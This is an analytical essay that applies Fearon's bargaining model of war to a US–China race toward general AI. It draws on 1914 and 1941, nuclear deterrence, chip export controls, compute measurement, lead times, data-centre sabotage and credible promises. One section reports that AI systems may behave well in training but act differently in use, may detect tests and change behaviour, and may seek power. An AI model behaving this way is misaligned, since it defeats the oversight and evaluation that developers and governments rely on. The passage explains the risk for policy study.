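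Events since 2022 also count somewhat against Copeland's warning, which he published in August of that year. Two months later, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips made with American equipment anywhere in the world, including in Taiwan, and China has not invaded Taiwan. Copeland could fairly answer that China can still buy ordinary chips and trade with most of the world, so its expectations of future trade have not collapsed as Japan's did.

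### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of chip export controls want to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces and preserve the American lead in AI. Copeland concedes that open trade can help a dependent state catch up and become a long-term threat. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger 2023) considers whether the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking tools more widely, to prolong China's reliance on imported chips and so help deter it. Roosevelt had a similar idea about Japan's reliance on American oil. A threat to cut off supplies works only while the target still receives them, so it could no longer restrain Japan once the American oil stopped.

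Critics doubt that the controls achieve their aims. Steinfeld (2025) argues that they burden American companies in chip research and design, where the United States is strongest, and risk unwanted effects on Chinese industry and politics. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, is more concerned about Taiwan and advises Washington not to provoke Beijing unnecessarily.

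Much of this disagreement depends on when transformative AI will arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the controls could limit China if transformative AI is two or three years away. If it is a decade away, China has much longer to build its own chip industry.

The comparison with 1941 makes the choice about chip controls harder. If AGI is close, the controls are most useful, but Chinese leaders who believed it was close would have the most reason to fear being left behind for good. Copeland's compromise of selling chips but not the machines that make them would ease that fear, but it would give China the computing power that supporters of the controls most want to deny it.

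## Where the comparison with artificial general intelligence fails

A government that feared a rival's AGI might see its choice much as German and Japanese leaders saw theirs. Unlike them, it would have nuclear weapons. It would also know less about its rival and have more ways to act without going to war. Most of these differences make an attack less likely, but several depend on what leaders believe and could disappear quickly.

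### Nuclear war as the price of attack

Germany's and Japan's enemies had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, which raises c, the cost of war, in Fearon's condition for attack:

**d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².**

In the earlier examples, d (the weight given to the next period) was 0.9, c was 2, and the right side was 0.02. When the rival's chance of winning rose from 0.4 (p1) to 0.7 (p2), the left side was 0.23, which led to war.

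Now suppose that war causes losses of 100, ten times what the whole stake is worth for ever. The right side becomes 100 × 0.01, or 1. The left side reaches its maximum of 0.9 only if the rival has no chance of winning now and is certain to win later. Even that is less than 1, so no shift in power can justify an attack.

The formula even understates the case for peace, because it allows for concessions as bad as a nuclear war, when the rival can take no more than the whole stake. A state that waits and loses everything ends up with about 0, compared with −90 at best for a state that fights.

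The result can reverse if leaders expect the rival to destroy the state itself. With p1 at 0.4, war now is worth 6 − 100, or −94. If leaders are sure that the rival will destroy their state in the next period, and they count that as a loss of 200, waiting is worth 1 − 0.9 × 200, or −179, so they attack. They would do the same for any loss above about 106, which means they need only consider destruction slightly worse than a nuclear war.

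They would also have to be fairly sure that destruction was coming. With the loss at 200, attacking makes sense only if they put the chance of destruction above about 53 per cent, even if survival would mean losing the entire stake. The attack would also have to remove the danger, and a few months' delay might not be enough.

Leaders might instead convince themselves that an attack would stay limited. If they put the chance of nuclear war at one in ten and ignore other costs, the expected cost falls to 10 and the right side to 0.1. The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is then enough for an attack again. Deterrence seems more likely to fail this way, because leaders need only be optimistic about escalation. But the calculation exaggerates the temptation to attack, since a limited strike would also gain less than a war.

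### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

A state could escape retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by intercepting almost all of them in flight. Fearon, in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them would work is only about 37 per cent. The defender could also add decoys and move its forces at random, and no attacker, however intelligent, could predict random movements.

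Hacking might disable a rival's communications, but the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Fearon expects governments to respond by separating nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Better missile defences would encourage states to deliver weapons in other ways. Russia has already worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defence.

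If Fearon is right, economic growth also matters less than it did in 1914. More soldiers and railways made Russia better able to overrun Germany. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about conventional war. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but it would still be a gamble because opponents adapt and avoid being predictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have left the attacking army cut off. Weisiger adds that victory does not guarantee political control, as the United States discovered in Iraq and Afghanistan.

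Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he regards near-universal mind control as fanciful. He also accepts that AI could make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable for a time, and that efforts to make them secure again could be dangerous. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent crises. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A crisis over Taiwan could escalate in this way even if neither side thought it could win a war.

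Rendall and colleagues object that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right. But it does not identify a particular weapon or date for a government to fear, whereas Moltke could point to Russia's railway plans and the year 1917.

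### Forecasts that leaders may not believe

The German General Staff treated Russia's growth as almost certain, but few governments could be so sure about AGI. If c is 2 again, and leaders see a 20 per cent chance that the rival's odds will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and an 80 per cent chance that they will not change, the average value of p2 is 0.46. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.4, or 0.014, which is below 0.02, so peace holds even without nuclear weapons.

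The margin is narrow, however. If leaders raise their estimate from 20 to 23 per cent, the left side is about 0.022 and they attack. If they expect AGI to make the rival certain to win, a chance of about 17 per cent is enough for them to attack, assuming the worst outcome is losing the whole stake. One impressive demonstration could change an official's estimate by three percentage points.

Uncertainty also gives leaders a reason to wait for better information, provided they can still act when they get it. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects that they could, because he thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even after it emerges, scientists would have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the products, which could take years.

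Mazarr's forecast resembles the version of Fearon's model in which power shifts in six small steps and the declining state never attacks. An intelligence explosion would resemble the version in which power shifts in one large jump. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on which forecast is right, and no government can know that yet.

### Measuring a rival's AI

Divisions and warships take years to raise or build, so Germany and Japan could count their rivals' forces well in advance. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps observes that AI has no such visible indicators, because much of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot inspect. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to.

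Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to a military force that rivals can count, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. But even informed outsiders can misjudge how much computing a model needed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

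Someone who makes this mistake will overrate a developer's hardware and underrate its methods. A government could then dismiss a rival that had few chips but good researchers, or expect too much from an agreement that limited or monitored large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for such agreements, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous systems. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models and that the largest might have used more.

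Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published his company's record on another measure, *pretraining loss*. This measure reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. Loss does not capture gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a government that tracked only loss could miss large advances.

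Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other figures for companies to publish, including how much of their AI research is done by AI. That figure would give one of the best early signs of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. A foreign government would still have to trust the evaluators, and it would learn nothing about a project that stayed secret.

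Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how to deal with this uncertainty. Kreps thinks a faster and more open path to AGI could be safer than a long period of secrecy, because governments that cannot see a rival's progress will assume the worst. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies to neglect safety and leaves governments less time to manage a crisis. Kreps's proposal also depends on states revealing their progress, and she concedes that a state hoping for a temporary advantage might refuse.

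When progress toward AGI is poorly measured, a government that doubts AGI will matter is probably less worried, while one that has begun to fear it is probably more so. Weak evidence could not reassure a government already convinced that a rival was close to a decisive advantage. Mazarr warns that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia".

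### How long a lead might last

In 1941 Japan expected to fall further behind the United States every year, whereas followers in AI have so far stayed within months of the leaders. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the computer scientist Ion Stoica said that open models, especially Chinese ones, had been six to nine months behind but might now be only two or three. The Chinese news site Guancha relayed his estimate in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) ("'China's AI Is Only Two or Three Months Behind', and Silicon Valley Is Rattled") and quoted an unnamed Anthropic executive who put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to twelve months. Mozilla put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

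The gap between American and Chinese models depends on the task. In a joint British and American government evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a set of cyber tests on which the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026; reported by Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A military planner would care more about that difference than about a general ranking. All these comparisons concern released models, and a company may be further ahead with models it keeps private.

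A follower that expects to catch up within a year has much less reason to fight. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones so close together that none will have time to reshape the international order before the others catch up. Theft could shorten a lead further. Brundage notes that the leading companies could not reliably stop determined foreign governments from stealing their models, though the thief would still need computing power to run them.

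A short lead can create another danger, however, because it gives the leader a closing window of its own. Suppose that AGI raises the leader's chance of winning a war to 70 per cent, and that the leader expects this to fall to 40 per cent once its rival catches up. For the leader, p1 is 0.3 and p2 is 0.6, so the left side of the condition is 0.54 − 0.3, or 0.24. It should attack unless its losses from war would be very large. This helps explain why Burdette and Demelash of RAND thought a state would be more likely to attack to protect a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

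A lead of a few months would also matter much more in an intelligence explosion, because the leader could pull further ahead while the follower copied the leader's older systems. The short gaps of 2026 are therefore good evidence against a lasting monopoly only if AI progress remains fairly steady.

### Private companies and what they promise

The Russian state raised its own army, and the United States Congress authorised the warships that worried Japan, but private companies are building the most advanced American AI. Their schedules may differ from the government's, and a rival may not know whose intentions to judge. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company. That doubt would make the AGI less frightening to them than a government weapon.

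But governments can buy what companies build. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point to American defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They add that a rival may think companies and the government are more closely linked than they are. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surpassed the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

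Companies also have a reason to describe AGI as world-changing, because this attracts investment. Mueller advises the American government not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he notes that the government has little influence on the discussion compared with the companies. In 1914 Russia's war minister alarmed Germany with boastful newspaper articles, but the tsar could have told him to stop. A president has less control over what an AI company's chief executive tells investors.

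### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

Moltke had no way to slow Russia's railways except war. A government worried about a rival's AI has other options, such as spying, hacking and covert sabotage. It could also let the rival go first and copy the results. Mueller thinks China might prefer this if it expected to use AGI better than the United States could, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

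These options let a frightened government act without starting a war. They may also tempt it to do more than it otherwise would, because an attack that risks little can seem worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to go unidentified. Mueller also warns that retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly give up its own weaker AI programme to cripple the leader's. A covert attack could also start the larger war the attacker hoped to avoid if the victim discovers it.

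An open attack on data centres would be a much bigger step, and it might not stop the programme. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Most of the world's AI computing power is also outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the world total equalled about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

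By Kaplan's figure, a developer might need only a small part of that total to train a replacement model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though training runs usually achieve less than half of that. At 40 per cent of the full speed, 200,000 of these chips, or 1 per cent of the world total, could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The developer might not have to retrain the model if it had kept a copy elsewhere.

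An AI programme needs computing power for experiments as well as for training models, and an intelligence explosion would probably require much more to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers. Destroying the largest data centres could therefore slow a programme at the moment its rival feared most. The attacker would have to rely on the poor measurements already described to estimate how much time this would gain.

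Attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 made the idea less theoretical. But they are weak evidence about whether a state could disable the AI industry of the United States or China, which are much larger and can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attacks are better evidence that data centres need the kind of protection Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

Such protection could make rivals harder to reassure, because a rival that can no longer stop a project by force has to rely entirely on the other side's promises. Mueller accepts that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible and also leave it vulnerable enough to reassure rivals, but he thinks most protective measures are worth taking because they add little to the state's ability to attack.

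### The winner may not control what it has built

German leaders feared what Russia would do with its new army, but they had no reason to think that the army would escape the tsar's control and pursue aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues regard such a loss of control as a danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system might behave well during training and then act differently in use. Some current systems can often detect tests and adjust their behaviour. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043.

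This danger makes victory less attractive. Suppose, as in the nuclear example, that holding the whole stake is worth 10 and the destruction of the state is worth −200. If the winner has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed by its own system, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200, or −0.5, slightly worse than having nothing. A government that believed these numbers would have good reason to slow down even if it were certain to win the race.

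The state that is behind has a further reason to attack, because it has to fear both what its rival may do with the system and what the system may do if the rival loses control. Even a trustworthy promise from the rival addresses only the first danger. But an attack would not remove the second if the attacker then built the same kind of system itself.

The shared danger also gives the two sides something to agree on. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, and he suggests they could begin with common standards for human oversight. Pachocki's proposal for common limits has a similar purpose, though it concerns companies rather than governments. Germany and Russia had no comparable reason to cooperate over railways in Poland, because Germany felt more threatened as the railways made Russia safer. However, a government will see the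 common interest only if it believes the danger is real.

### What carries over from 1914 and 1941

Leaders might not believe that nuclear deterrence is secure or that AI leads are short, even if both are true. Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than when it arrives or its actual capabilities. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation led into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race decisively. Weisiger agrees that beliefs matter but is more optimistic. He thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how quickly it will matter.

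A rising state also finds it as hard to reassure its rival as Russia did. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give two reasons why such a promise becomes less believable as American power grows.

The first is called the *power shift problem*. A promise has to bind a future government that may be far stronger than the present one, so penalties that would hurt today may no longer matter. A large sum of money held as a guarantee could look trivial after years of rapid growth, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a broken promise. This is the commitment problem in Fearon's model, made worse by the size of the expected shift.

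The second, the *type shift problem*, is that a government's aims can change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. Even an honest promise therefore cannot remove the fear of what a government will want later. Jagow had this fear about Russia in 1914.

Patell and Guest then review the usual ways states make promises believable. A government can stake its reputation on a public pledge, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gained from it. It can spend money now to show good intentions, but an aggressive government would be just as willing to pay, because it also wants to avoid an attack while it is vulnerable and has more to gain later. A more promising method is to hand over assets that the United States would get back only if it kept its word, but the assets would have to be worth more than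 the gains from domination, and few governments would risk that much.

The strongest guarantee would be to build AI systems that could not, or would not, help to destroy another state. This resembles Fearon's suggestion that a rising state could limit the sources of its own strength. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and make sure that no secret ones existed. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system that these helped to build, and inventions with both peaceful and military uses.

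Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if the rival is uncertain, because a promise then only has to reduce the rival's fear, not end it. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 70 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get there first if it can, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use the advantage to take everything. Multiplied together, these give China about a 25 per cent chance of losing everything, above the 17 per cent at which a state attacks in the earlier example without nuclear weapons. If American promises reduce the last figure from 50 to 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 15 per cent and peace holds. The promises would also only have to last until China caught up or found another way to protect itself.
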